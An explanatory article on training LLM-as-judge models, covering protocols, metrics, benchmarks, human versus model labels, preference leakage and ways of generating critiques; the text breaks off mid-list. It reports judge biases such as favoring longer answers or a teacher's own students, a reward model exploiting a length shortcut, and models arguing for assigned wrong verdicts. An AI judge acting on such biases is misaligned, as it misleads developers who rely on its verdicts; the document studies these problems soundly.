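# Training LLM-as-judge models on human and strong-model preferences

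## What is a trained judge, and what does it learn to do?

A judge is a language model that evaluates other models' responses. It may pick the better of two answers, score one answer from 1 to 5, or decide whether an answer meets a stated requirement, and it often writes a short explanation. Developers use judges to compare models, to choose among several candidate answers, and to supply the reward signal when they train new models. A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that is given only instructions in its prompt, while a trained judge has been trained further on example evaluations labeled by people or a stronger model.

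### Why models judge, and why people began to train them

Automatic evaluation is older than large language models. Metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE measure how many words an output shares with a reference text. They do badly on open-ended tasks, according to the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). Two good gift suggestions, for example, may not have a word in common. People can judge such answers, but this takes time and money. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, at $20 for every 20 questions, and collected about 3,000 votes.

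They then gave the same comparisons to GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time on the opening questions, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fall to 66% and 63%. GPT-4's higher agreement does not mean that it judged better than people, because any judge that tracks the majority gets this advantage, as Zheng and colleagues point out. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of voters agrees, but a judge that answers A agrees with two of the three voters.

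Researchers soon raised practical objections to prompting GPT-4 as a judge. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, put the cost of evaluating four model variants in four sizes on 1,000 test items at over $2,000. They also objected that a provider can change the model behind its interface at any time, after which nobody can reproduce the old scores. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *PandaLM*, were also concerned about privacy, since using a remote judge requires sending the data to another company.

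The remaining reason to train a judge is to fit it to a chosen standard. A general model judges by its own default idea of a good answer, while a user may want to know which answer is more playful, or more careful about cultural sensitivities. In 2023, Prometheus found that even the largest open model it tested, with 70 billion parameters, applied such custom criteria poorly compared with proprietary models. It therefore trained a 13-billion-parameter judge on 1,000 different rubrics, the written criteria that a judge must apply. On 45 test rubrics, with a reference answer supplied, the judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.897, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4.

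In a small early experiment, described in an appendix, Zheng and colleagues trained Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, to judge answers using 20,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. Before training, the model gave the same verdict at most 16% of the time when the order of the two answers was swapped, and between 22% and 79% of its outputs, depending on the prompt, did not follow the required format. After training, consistency rose to 65%, and agreement with voters, excluding ties, reached 85.5%, compared with 87% for GPT-4. Part of the improvement came from the design rather than the votes, because the trained version could only choose among A, B and tie and so could not produce a badly formatted answer.

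Privacy and version control are weaker reasons to train a judge in 2026 than they were in 2023, because anyone can now download a strong general model, run it on private hardware and keep its weights fixed. *JudgeProfile* (2026) tests several such models as judges, including Gemma-4-31B and Qwen 3.6-27B. Cost is still a reason to train one, because a small judge is cheaper to run over millions of responses. Training also still makes sense when the judge has to apply a standard that differs from a general model's.

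### The input and the output

Two papers from Salesforce AI Research set out the task in nearly identical notation, and it fits most of the judges in the literature. They are Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, and Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*. The judge maps an input to an output:

$$x = (p, q, R) \;\longrightarrow\; y = (c, j)$$

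Here $p$ is the instruction to the judge, which states the protocol (the form of the evaluation task) and the rubric. $q$ is the user's original prompt, and $R$ contains the one or two responses under evaluation. In the output, $c$ is the critique, a written explanation, and $j$ is the verdict. A judge can also give only the verdict, which Xu and colleagues write as $y = (\emptyset, j)$. A judgement is the verdict together with its critique, if there is one.

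Three protocols cover most of the work:

- **Pairwise.** $R$ holds two responses to one prompt, and the verdict names the better one, A or B. Some versions allow a tie.
- **Rating.** $R$ holds one response, and the verdict is a score, usually a whole number from 1 to 5. In Prometheus the rubric describes both the criterion and what each of the five scores means.
- **Binary.** $R$ holds one response, and the verdict is yes or no to a stated criterion.

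Rating and binary judgements are both pointwise: the judge evaluates each response on its own. Rating ten models takes ten judgements per prompt, while comparing every pair takes 45, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. But Zheng and colleagues warn that ratings can miss small differences between two answers, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes.

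Most human datasets contain the input and a correct verdict, usually written $j^\star$, but no critique, because written critiques are expensive to collect. A developer who wants to train a judge to write critiques must therefore get them from another source.

### One question under three protocols

A judge might compare two responses to the prompt "In one sentence, why does the Moon have phases?" Response A is "The Moon has phases because the Earth's shadow covers part of it." Response B is "The Sun always lights half of the Moon. As the Moon orbits the Earth, we see more or less of that lit half." Response A is wrong but obeys the length limit, while Response B is right but one sentence too long. The training texts below use the output format of the Salesforce judge in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*.

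For the pairwise protocol, suppose the rubric puts factual correctness first and obedience to instructions second. The judge learns to produce this text:

```
**Reasoning:** Response A keeps to one sentence but attributes the
Moon's phases to the Earth's shadow, which causes lunar eclipses
instead. Response B gives the right cause but takes two sentences.
The rubric puts correctness first, so Response B is better.

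**Result:** B
```

For the rating protocol the judge gets Response B alone. The rubric reserves 5 for a correct answer of the requested length, gives 4 to a correct answer of the wrong length, 2 or 3 to a partly correct answer, and 1 to an answer with the wrong cause:

```
**Reasoning:** The response correctly explains that phases depend on
how much of the sunlit half is visible from Earth. It uses two
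sentences where the prompt allows one, so it cannot score 5.

**Result:** 4
```

For the binary protocol, let the criterion be "Does the response consist of exactly one sentence?" With Response B as input again, the target is:

```
**Reasoning:** The response has two sentences, and the criterion
requires exactly one.

**Result:** No
```

In separate inputs, Response A would get a score of 1 and a Yes. The Yes is correct even though the answer is false, because the criterion concerns only the number of sentences. The pairwise verdict depends just as much on the rubric. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) propose that a judge should check instructions first, then correctness, then style, and on a strict reading of that order Response A wins. A judge therefore has to learn to apply the standard given in the input, as well as learning which answers people tend to like.

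The order of the output also matters, because a language model produces text from left to right and its verdict can be based on the critique only if the critique comes first. The Salesforce and Prometheus judges write the critique before the verdict, while PandaLM's training examples put the verdict first and the reason after it.

### How a scalar reward model differs

Preference labels had a use before anyone trained judges on them. A scalar reward model learns from the same kind of pairs, but its output is one number per response and no text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the subject, describes the usual construction: take a language model and add a small linear layer that turns its final internal state into a single score. Training then fits the scores to the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If $s(q,a)$ is the score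 of response $a$ to prompt $q$, the probability that a person prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b \mid q) = \frac{e^{s(q,a)}}{e^{s(q,a)} + e^{s(q,b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(q,a) - s(q,b))}}$$

If Response B in the Moon example scores 1.2 and Response A scores −0.8, the difference is 2 and the predicted probability that a person prefers B is about 88%. Scores of 101.2 and 99.2 would give the same probability because the formula uses only the difference. A Bradley-Terry score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another score, unlike a 4 under a rubric, which has a fixed meaning.

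The scalar model scores each response separately, so the order of presentation cannot affect the result, and it can never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It is also fast, whereas Wang and colleagues concede that writing a critique takes extra time, which matters when a system must rank candidate answers while a user waits. However, the scalar model does not explain its scores, and in its standard form it does not use a rubric. It learns its criteria from the training pairs, so changing them means training again. The distinction between judges and reward models is not sharp, and Tan and colleagues describe judges as a form of generative reward model because their verdicts can also serve as rewards. They expect the two lines of work to converge.

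### The training methods in brief

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model an input and an example judgement, then raises the probability the model assigns to each word of that judgement. It includes no examples of judgements to avoid.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of judgements of the same input, one chosen and one rejected. It raises the probability of the chosen judgement relative to the rejected one, and measures the change against a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model.

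In reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own judgements and receives a reward when the verdict matches the label. GRPO, a widely used variant, compares each judgement's reward with the rewards of other judgements sampled for the same input.

The early judges of 2023 were trained with SFT on outputs from a stronger teacher model, such as GPT-4. According to Xu and colleagues, DPO judges followed in 2024, and more recent work turned to reinforcement learning.

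### How to score a judge

The basic measure for pairwise judges is accuracy, the share of pairs on which the verdict matches the label. Random guessing gives 50%. Plain accuracy can hide position bias, the tendency to favor a response because of its place in the prompt, so many evaluations present each pair twice, with the responses swapped. Consistent accuracy counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders, which lowers the random-guessing score to 25%. A judge that always answers A scores 50% on plain accuracy over both orders but 0% on consistent accuracy. A judge that is right 80% of the time in each order can have a consistent accuracy between 60% and 80%, depending on how often its errors in the two orders fall on the same pairs.

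Published figures do not always use the stricter measure. Wang and colleagues ran both orders on most of their pairwise benchmarks and reported the better of the two runs, which is more lenient for every model in the table. Their numbers can be compared with each other but not with consistent accuracy from another paper.

Ratings need a different measure, because a 4 where the label is 5 is a smaller error than a 1. The usual choice is the Pearson correlation between the judge's scores $g_i$ and the human scores $h_i$:

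$$r = \frac{\sum_i (g_i - \bar g)(h_i - \bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (g_i - \bar g)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2}}$$

The correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. It does not measure how harsh or lenient a judge is. A judge that gives 1, 2, 3 and 4 where people gave 2, 3, 4 and 5 has a correlation of 1, even though every score is wrong. This is harmless when ranking models, but it is a serious fault if a score of 4 is the threshold for release.

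Accuracy can also be used to score binary verdicts, as Wang and colleagues do, but it misleads when one answer dominates. If 90 of 100 claims deserve a yes, a judge that always says yes is 90% accurate. Macro-F1 corrects for this by averaging the F1 scores for yes and no. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the judge is right when it gives that answer) and recall (the share of cases deserving that answer that it identifies). The judge that always says yes gets an F1 of 0.95 for yes and 0 for no, so its macro-F1 is about 0.47.

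### The benchmarks that recur

- **RewardBench**, by Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, pairs a better and a worse response to prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, and reports accuracy.
- **RewardBench 2**, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, mostly uses new human prompts and sets one correct response among four, so that guessing gives 25%; one of its six domains tests questions with several right answers.
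- **JudgeBench** has 350 pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, each with one objectively correct and one incorrect response from the same model. GPT-4o barely beat guessing in 2024, while *JudgeProfile* lists scores above 75% for most of the recent models it tests.
- **BiGGen Bench** is a rating benchmark with 77 tasks across nine abilities, such as reasoning and tool use, and Wang and colleagues use its human scores as labels.
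- **FLASK**, from *FLASK* (2023), breaks response quality into 12 skills and has ratings from both people and GPT-4.
- **LLM-AggreFact**, from *MiniCheck* (2024), is a binary benchmark in which the judge decides whether a document supports a claim.
- **InfoBench**, from *InFoBench* (2024), splits a complex instruction into separate requirements, each with its own yes-or-no question. Wang and colleagues keep only the 930 questions on which all the human experts gave the same answer.

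## Who supplies the labels, and what errors come with them?

All the training methods need inputs with a known correct verdict. A person or a stronger model can supply that verdict, or the developer can build the example so that the answer is known in advance. The choice matters because a judge learns the patterns in its labels, including the mistaken ones.

### Labels from people

Human labels are votes, ratings and expert annotations. SFR-Judge, a Salesforce model from Wang and colleagues, draws on 17 human-annotated datasets, which include Chatbot Arena votes, helpfulness ratings, reports of unsupported claims and checks of individual steps in mathematical solutions. Annotators rarely give written reasons for their labels. Some datasets include the instructions annotators followed, and Wang and colleagues copied these into the judge's rubric where they could, because whether a label is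 correct depends on the question the annotator was answering.

### Labels from stronger models

A strong model can supply a verdict and a reason together. GPT-4 did this for Prometheus and JudgeLM, both from 2023, and later studies use newer models as teachers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to label about 164,000 examples and treated its verdicts as correct by definition. This keeps the experiment clean but leaves open whether people would agree with the resulting judge.

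Developers can also try to get the teacher model to apply a human standard. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave its labeling models the human annotators' guideline, minus the passages about using language models and web search, along with up to eight labeled examples.

### Labels known by construction

If a question has a checkable answer, its label doesn't have to depend on anyone's opinion. Xu and colleagues used such labels at scale for FARE, a pair of judges with 8 and 20 billion parameters. They started with 1.4 million existing examples, labeled by people or frontier models. This collection had gaps: few examples asked whether a single answer was correct, most pairwise examples were about chat, and the hard problems written for training newer reasoning models were missing.

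To fill the gaps, they built about 1.1 million more examples in two ways. For tool use, where a model has to write a correctly formed call to a program, they broke correct calls by introducing a wrong data type, a missing or extra argument, or malformed syntax. For mathematics and logical reasoning, they took questions with known answers, sampled up to 20 responses per question from 12 models in six families, and graded each response against the answer. They paired correct responses with incorrect ones to make pairwise examples, and used single responses as binary examples. They sampled from a variety of models because a judge trained on only one model's mistakes may miss another's.

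The method works only for questions with checkable answers, not for judging which of two condolence letters is kinder. It also checks only the final answer, so a solution with two errors that cancel out enters the data as correct.

A constructed label can also be wrong, because a response written to fail may turn out fine. To catch such errors, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, have one model write a new response that should get the opposite label and another check the pair in both orders. Their example counts imply that for between 1% and 15% of items, depending on the criterion, no response passed this check.

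### The recipes compared

| Judge | First released | Base model | Source of the verdicts | Training examples | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | 2023 | LLaMA | GPT-3.5 | 300,000 | SFT |
| Vicuna judge | 2023 | Vicuna-13B | Chatbot Arena votes | 20,000 | SFT |
| Auto-J | 2023 | LLaMA-2-13B-chat | Existing preference labels; GPT-4 ratings | No single count | SFT |
| Prometheus | 2023 | Llama-2-Chat-13B | GPT-4 | 100,000 | SFT |
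| JudgeLM | 2023 | Models of 7B to 33B | GPT-4 | 100,000 | SFT |
| SFR-Judge | 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B and 70B, NeMo-12B | 17 human-annotated and 5 model-annotated datasets | 680,000 pairs | DPO and SFT |
| Selene Mini | 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B | 16 public datasets | 577,000 | DPO and SFT |
| FARE | 2025 | Qwen3-8B-Base, gpt-oss-20B | Existing human and model labels; construction | 2.5 million | SFT on the judge's own correct judgements |

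The five rows for 2023 largely follow an overview by Zangooei and colleagues, which needs two corrections. It lists only GPT-4 ratings and critiques for Auto-J, whereas Wang and colleagues describe GPT-4 as adding explanations to existing preference labels. It also lists DPO as SFR-Judge's only objective, but the training loss includes an SFT term.

The example counts are not strictly comparable, because the Vicuna judge's 20,000 examples are separate votes, while some of SFR-Judge's 680,000 pairs repeat another pair's verdict with the critique removed.

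Since 2024 the larger judges have pooled many datasets, so developers now choose between human and model labels one dataset at a time. Models can also influence which labels are kept. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) scored four of its largest datasets with an existing reward model and dropped the examples that fell below a threshold. The filtering helped considerably on some datasets and made little difference on others.

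### What goes wrong with human labels

People disagree with each other. Two voters in the study by Zheng and colleagues agreed 81% of the time when ties were excluded, and this limits the score any judge can reach against single votes. Suppose that every pair has one truly better answer and that each voter independently finds it with probability $p$. Two voters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

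$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.81 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.89$$

A perfect judge would then match a single vote only 89% of the time. The assumption that one answer is better may be false. If one voter wants brevity and another wants detail, neither is mistaken, and a single label doesn't show that their preferences differ.

A shared rubric probably helps annotators agree. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), two annotators used detailed rubrics to compare records of AI agents' actions, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.71 and 0.86. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and 81% agreement on an evenly split two-way choice corresponds to 0.62. However, the annotators did not see pairs on which model judges had given inconsistent verdicts, so they probably saw fewer close calls.

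Votes from the general public can also reflect a different standard from the one a developer needs. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter scalar reward model on 155,577 Arena votes. They tested it on science, mathematics and coding pairs labelled by qualified annotators or automatic checks. The test loss was 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 of a model that always predicts 50%. At that loss, the model typically gave the preferred response a probability of about 52%.

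When Driss and colleagues gave each vote its own weight, the loss fell to 0.557, or about 57%. They set the weights by calculating how slightly more emphasis on each vote would change the loss on a separate set of science, mathematics and coding examples. The votes therefore contained a useful signal that ordinary training, which counts every vote equally, had mostly missed, so the model's small size may not be the only reason it did poorly on science.

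Some votes do not reflect a sincere opinion. Arena had flagged 10,000 examples as bot-generated or adversarial, and adding them to the training data could make the reward model worse, especially when there were few genuine votes. Using learned weights fixed this in almost all cases.

A model can also learn to reward length itself if longer responses win more often in the training data, because doing so lowers its loss. When Driss and colleagues kept only the small fraction of votes that standard data-selection methods ranked highest, the remaining preferences leaned toward longer responses and test loss rose sharply. They consider the length shortcut a plausible explanation for the rise. *Atla Selene Mini* lists a preference for longer responses among the known biases of prompted judges too, so switching to model labels would not remove the problem.

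### What goes wrong with model labels

How well a teacher's labels match human ones depends heavily on the task. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) used an Nvidia model to decide whether answers matched a reference, and the model agreed with 97.5% of 3,212 human annotations. *VA-Judger* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 pairs of video clips with sound, chosen because the two clips were close in quality. Gemini agreed with people on only 60% of the pairs, with a margin of error of about seven points, while guessing would give 50%. Some of the disagreement may be noise in the human labels, since close pairs are hard for people too. *VA-Judger* still replaced Gemini's choices with human ones, because its judge was meant to represent human taste.

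Labels from strong models can also be hard to reproduce. For one criterion, whether a passage reads as AI-generated, Zangooei and colleagues took their labels from a majority vote of five frontier models. When they prompted GPT 5.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 to judge passages by this criterion, the two models had macro-F1 scores of 0.36 and 0.30. Giving the same answer every time scores 0.33 on a balanced set. The most likely explanation is that the labels depended on how the question was put to the five models.

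A teacher's errors are also likely to be systematic. Random mistakes by many annotators partly cancel out over a large dataset, whereas one model tends to repeat its mistake in every similar case. Driss and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified linear regression. The training labels are correct on one half of the input space and off by an amount $\delta$ on the other half. The model trains on $n$ of these examples and then on a small, fixed number of correct ones. However large $n$ becomes, the expected error $\mathcal{R}$ does not go away:

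$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \mathcal{R} \;\geq\; c\,\delta^2, \qquad c > 0$$

If the correct examples are used instead to select which training data to keep, the error goes to zero. The proof shows that more labels from the same teacher need not fix a systematic error. It covers a special family of regression problems with more features than examples, so it does not show how large the effect is in a language model.

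### Preference leakage

A judge may systematically favor models that learned from it or from a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage* with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each of the three answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the trained models against each other on two public question sets.

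Let $W(i,j)$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, and let $A(i,j)$ be the average of $W(i,i)$ and $W(i,j)$. The preference leakage score for two models is

$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W(i,i)-A(i,j)}{A(i,j)} + \frac{W(j,j)-A(j,i)}{A(j,i)}\right)$$

Suppose each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins, while the other judge gives that student 40%. Each student's average is 50%, and 60% is a fifth higher than that, so the score is 20%.

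With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. With Qwen-2.5-14B, the scores for the same pairs were 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%. All the large scores involve Gemini, so with only three judges it is hard to tell whether the effect is general or comes from a difference in how Gemini and the other two judge.

Further tests used the GPT-4o and Gemini pair with Mistral students. The effect weakened as the judge became less closely related to the model that wrote the training answers:

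| Relation or training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Judge wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| Training answers came from the judge's student | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Judge from the same model series | 8.9% |
| Judge from the same company, different series | 2.8% |
| DPO, where the judge supplied only preferences | 5.2% |
| No training, only examples in the prompt | −2.7% |

The leakage seems to come largely from style. The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers, but a small trained classifier identified which of three students had written an answer with 82.4% accuracy. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralize their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

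The leakage score compares judges only with each other, so it cannot show which of them is biased. A separate test used human verdicts on pairs of answers, one of which came from a model trained on GPT-4's output, such as Vicuna. GPT-4's mistakes favored the related model by 17.8 percentage points. Adjusting the scores using a held-out set cut this to 7.3 points. The human labels make this stronger evidence of judge error than the leakage score, though GPT-4 may have overrated those answers for another reason, such as length.

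All of these judges were prompted rather than trained to judge. Li and colleagues count a judge as related to a model if it was trained on that model's output, but they test only the reverse case, in which a model trained on the judge's output writes the training answers. It is therefore an extrapolation to say that a small judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts also favors GPT-4's students. The DPO result gives some reason to expect a weaker effect from verdicts alone than from text the teacher wrote. A simple precaution is to use different models to write responses and to label them, as *Aligning Agents via Planning* does.

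Training data can also shift a judge's preferences in the other direction. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), Llama judges at first favored model-written summaries over human-written ones, and fine-tuning on human data reduced this bias the most. After that training, the smaller judge chose each model's summaries almost exactly 50% of the time. That could mean the judge had become fair, or that it could no longer tell the summaries apart. The models were not fine-tuned on verdicts, so the result is only indirect evidence about the choice of labels.

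### The same model trained on human and model labels

The cleanest test would be to train one judge twice on the same responses, once with human verdicts and once with a model's. The closest experiment is again by Driss and colleagues, who used a scalar reward model instead of a judge. They trained it separately on 45,000 human votes, on 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash, and on both together. They deliberately used more model labels because those are cheaper.

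With ordinary training, the human votes alone gave the lowest test loss, even though there were fewer than half as many of them as Gemini labels. The Gemini labels alone did poorly, and adding them to the votes didn't help. With learned weights, the test loss from Gemini labels alone came much closer to that from human votes alone, and combining the two gave a lower loss than either.

The human-trained version may have had an advantage because none of the test labels came from Gemini. The weights also require a trusted target set, and the two in this study had 3,000 and 6,796 examples. The result therefore supports using filtered model labels to extend a human-labeled set more than it supports replacing human labels altogether.

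Older evidence is more favorable to model labels. According to *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), Lee and colleagues found that training with AI preferences worked about as well as training with human ones on summarization and on helpful and harmless dialogue. They compared the final chat models, which can perform similarly even if the labels differ on many individual pairs.

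### Why judges agree more with GPT-4 than with people

The same question arises when a benchmark has two sets of labels. BiGGen Bench and FLASK both have ratings from people and from GPT-4, and Wang and colleagues report how ten judges correlate with each. Nine of the ten correlate better with GPT-4 than with people on both benchmarks. The exception, Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B, correlates only weakly with either set of ratings (0.20 to 0.29). Some of the results are:

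| Judge | BiGGen, human | BiGGen, GPT-4 | FLASK, human | FLASK, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| SFR-Judge-70B | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| SFR-Judge-8B | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Auto-J-13B | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

One explanation is that the judges and GPT-4 share a bias, with both giving higher scores for traits such as length or polish that matter less to people. The other explanation is that human ratings are noisier. Random noise lowers their correlation with any judge's scores, even if the judge tracks true quality perfectly.

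Under the noise explanation, human and GPT-4 ratings measure the same quality and differ only in random error, so the ratio of a judge's correlation with human ratings to its correlation with GPT-4 ratings should be the same for every judge. On BiGGen Bench the ratio is nearly constant, between 0.77 and 0.84 for nine of the ten judges. The exception is again Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B. GPT-4o and SFR-Judge-70B both have a ratio of 0.80, although GPT-4o comes from GPT-4's developer and SFR-Judge-70B is a Llama model trained largely on human-annotated datasets. On FLASK the same nine judges have higher and more spread-out ratios, from 0.84 to 0.95. The two Prometheus 2 models, which learned from GPT-4's feedback, have the lowest, as expected if they inherited its biases, but Auto-J also learned from GPT-4 and has one of the highest.

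This counts against the idea that the gap comes mainly from favoritism within the GPT-4 family. However, a bias that all language models share to a similar degree would also produce a nearly constant fraction. Averaging several human ratings per response would help distinguish such a bias from random error in the ratings, because it would shrink a gap caused by random error but not one caused by a shared bias.

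## How does a bare label become an explained judgement?

Because human labels rarely come with reasons, developers have a model write critiques, then use the labels to decide which ones to keep. The four main ways of doing this differ in which model writes the critiques, whether it is given the right verdict in advance, and whether a person supplied the label.

*Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces its judge, Con-J, with a school geometry question. A rectangular prism has a volume of 96 cubic decimeters and a base area of 16 square decimeters. What is its height? Response A writes 96 = 16 × h and gets 6 decimeters. Response B divides 96 by 16 and gets 5. If a person compares the two and prefers A, the dataset holds the question, both responses and the letter A.

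### Sampling critiques from a teacher

Auto-J turned bare labels into explained judgements in 2023. According to Wang and colleagues, a teacher model writes several judgements without seeing the label, and the developer keeps those whose verdict matches the label and uses them to train the judge with supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

SFR-Judge also uses judgements that reach the wrong verdict. For each input, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote 20 judgements at temperature 0.7, which adds enough randomness for them to differ. Those with the right verdict became chosen examples, and the rest became rejected ones.

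For the prism question, one sampled judgement might catch the arithmetic error and pick A. Another might praise Response B for its brevity and pick B. The judgement that picks A can serve as an SFT example as it stands:

```
INPUT
Select the better response to the question. Put correctness first.
Give your reasoning, then answer A or B.

Question: The volume of a rectangular prism is 96 cubic decimeters
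and its base area is 16 square decimeters. What is its height?
Response A: V = S × h, so 96 = 16 × h and h = 6 decimeters.
Response B: Height = 96 / 16 = 5 decimeters.

TARGET
**Reasoning:** Both responses correctly divide the volume by the base area. Since 96 / 16 = 6, Response A's answer of 6 is correct and Response B's answer of 5 is wrong. Response A is better.

**Result:** A
```

A DPO pair has the same input and two outputs:

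```
CHOSEN
**Reasoning:** Both responses divide the volume by the base area,
which is the right method. Response A gets 6, which is correct.
Response B gets 5, but 96 / 16 = 6. Response A is better.
```

**Result:** A

REJECTED

**Reasoning:** Both responses use the right method. Response A spells out algebra that such a simple question does not need. Response B reaches the answer in one line, so it is better.

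**Result:** B
```

A DPO pair needs at least one right and one wrong verdict on the same input. If each of $n$ samples is independently right with probability $p$, the chance of getting both kinds is

$$P(\text{both}) = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

If the teacher is right 90% of the time on an input, the chance of at least one wrong judgement in 20 samples is 88%. If it is right 99% of the time, the chance falls to 18%. Most of the very easy comparisons therefore yield no pair, which is probably no great loss.

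It also matters which model writes the rejected judgements. In an experiment earlier in the project, Wang and colleagues took them from either the 70-billion-parameter teacher or its 8-billion-parameter version, while the chosen judgements always came from the larger model. The judge trained on the larger model's rejected judgements averaged 78.8% on pairwise benchmarks, against 77.6% for the judge trained on the smaller model's. It also gave the same verdict after the two responses were swapped 85.9% of the time, against 80.7%. A likely reason is that when a weaker model writes all the rejected judgements, the judge can distinguish them from the chosen ones by style and has less need to learn what makes a verdict wrong.

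This method is weak because it checks only whether the verdict matches the label. A teacher that guesses still matches a pairwise label half the time. For the prism question, a critique that prefers A because it is longer would pass as easily as one that finds the error. Ratings are harder to match by luck, but requiring an exact match is crude because, when the label is 4, a 3 counts as wrong just as a 1 does.

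### Telling a model which verdict to defend

*Atla Selene Mini* describes assigning each example a correct and an incorrect verdict and having a model write a critique supporting each, rather than waiting for a model to produce both verdicts. For pairwise and binary examples, the incorrect verdict is the opposite of the correct one. If the correct verdict is a tie, the incorrect one is A or B, chosen at random. For ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, the incorrect score is chosen at random from those at least two points from the correct one, so a correct score of 2 is paired with a 4 or 5. This keeps near misses out of the rejected set. The prompt specifies that critiques should be concise, clear and actionable.

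Every labeled example can now yield a pair, however easy or hard it is, and two critiques are enough where SFR-Judge needed 20 samples. However, the model now has to argue for an assigned verdict instead of reaching its own. Asked to defend Response B on the prism question, a model might praise its brevity, or it might point out that 96 / 16 is 6 and still give the verdict B because the prompt demanded it. Before filtering, 23.7% of the rejected critiques did not fit their assigned verdicts, compared with 0.8% of the chosen ones. The gap may be this wide because it is harder to argue for the wrong side.

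The model will also write a case for a mistaken human label. Hiding the label from the teacher offers little protection when the teacher is sampled many times. If the teacher's judgement matches a mistaken label only 10% of the time, 20 samples will still include at least one match in 88% of cases, and that match becomes the chosen example.

### Sampling from the judge itself, with hints

Con-J trains a judge on its own judgements, without a separate teacher. The model being trained, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, writes eight judgements of each input. Those that agree with the human label count as right, and the rest count as wrong. If four are right and four are wrong, they give up to four DPO pairs, each with a right judgement preferred over a wrong one.

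All eight samples often agree, though. By the formula above, a model that is right 90% of the time on an input produces both verdicts in only 57% of such sets, and one that is right 99% of the time does so in 8%. Ye and colleagues add two hinted prompts, which together give one more pair. One states that A is better than B and asks for the rationale, and the other states the reverse. They say the prompts are for cases where all eight samples agree, but their published algorithm runs them on every input.

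During training, the judge sees the ordinary prompt without the hint and learns to prefer the critique it wrote when it knew the answer. The hinted pairs seem to help a good deal on creative writing, where accuracy was 72.4% with them and 61.3% without them. On code, the difference was under two points and not statistically significant.

Some outputs have no usable verdict. If a hinted output is badly formatted, the developers ask for the rationale alone and insert it into a template that already contains the verdict. In ordinary samples, they count a missing verdict as wrong. Many of these verdicts are missing because the critique hit the limit of 512 tokens (word fragments) before reaching a conclusion. When Ye and colleagues left these critiques out of the rejected set, the judge's critiques kept getting longer during training. Including them teaches the judge to finish within the limit,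 which could hurt its performance on tasks that need a long analysis.

DeepSeek's reward model, from *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), writes evaluation principles and critiques and then scores each response. Its first training stage combines repeated samples generated without a hint with one sample generated with a hint, which always names the best response. The developers reject the hinted sample if its scores are wrong, because the model can still fail to score the best response highest after being told which one it is.

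Learning from a teacher is not always clearly distinct from self-sampling. SFR-Judge-70B starts from the same Llama model that served as its teacher, so Wang and colleagues say its training can be viewed as a round of learning from its own filtered judgements. The 8-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions, by contrast, learn from a larger model.

### Making a response that should lose

The fourth method does without human preference labels altogether. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, start from instructions that people had written to chatbots and build both the responses and the label:

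1. A model answers the instruction normally. This response is the intended winner.
2. The model writes a modified instruction, "highly relevant but not semantically identical" to the original, and answers that one well. This response is the intended loser.
3. The current judge sees the original instruction with both responses in random order and writes 15 judgements.
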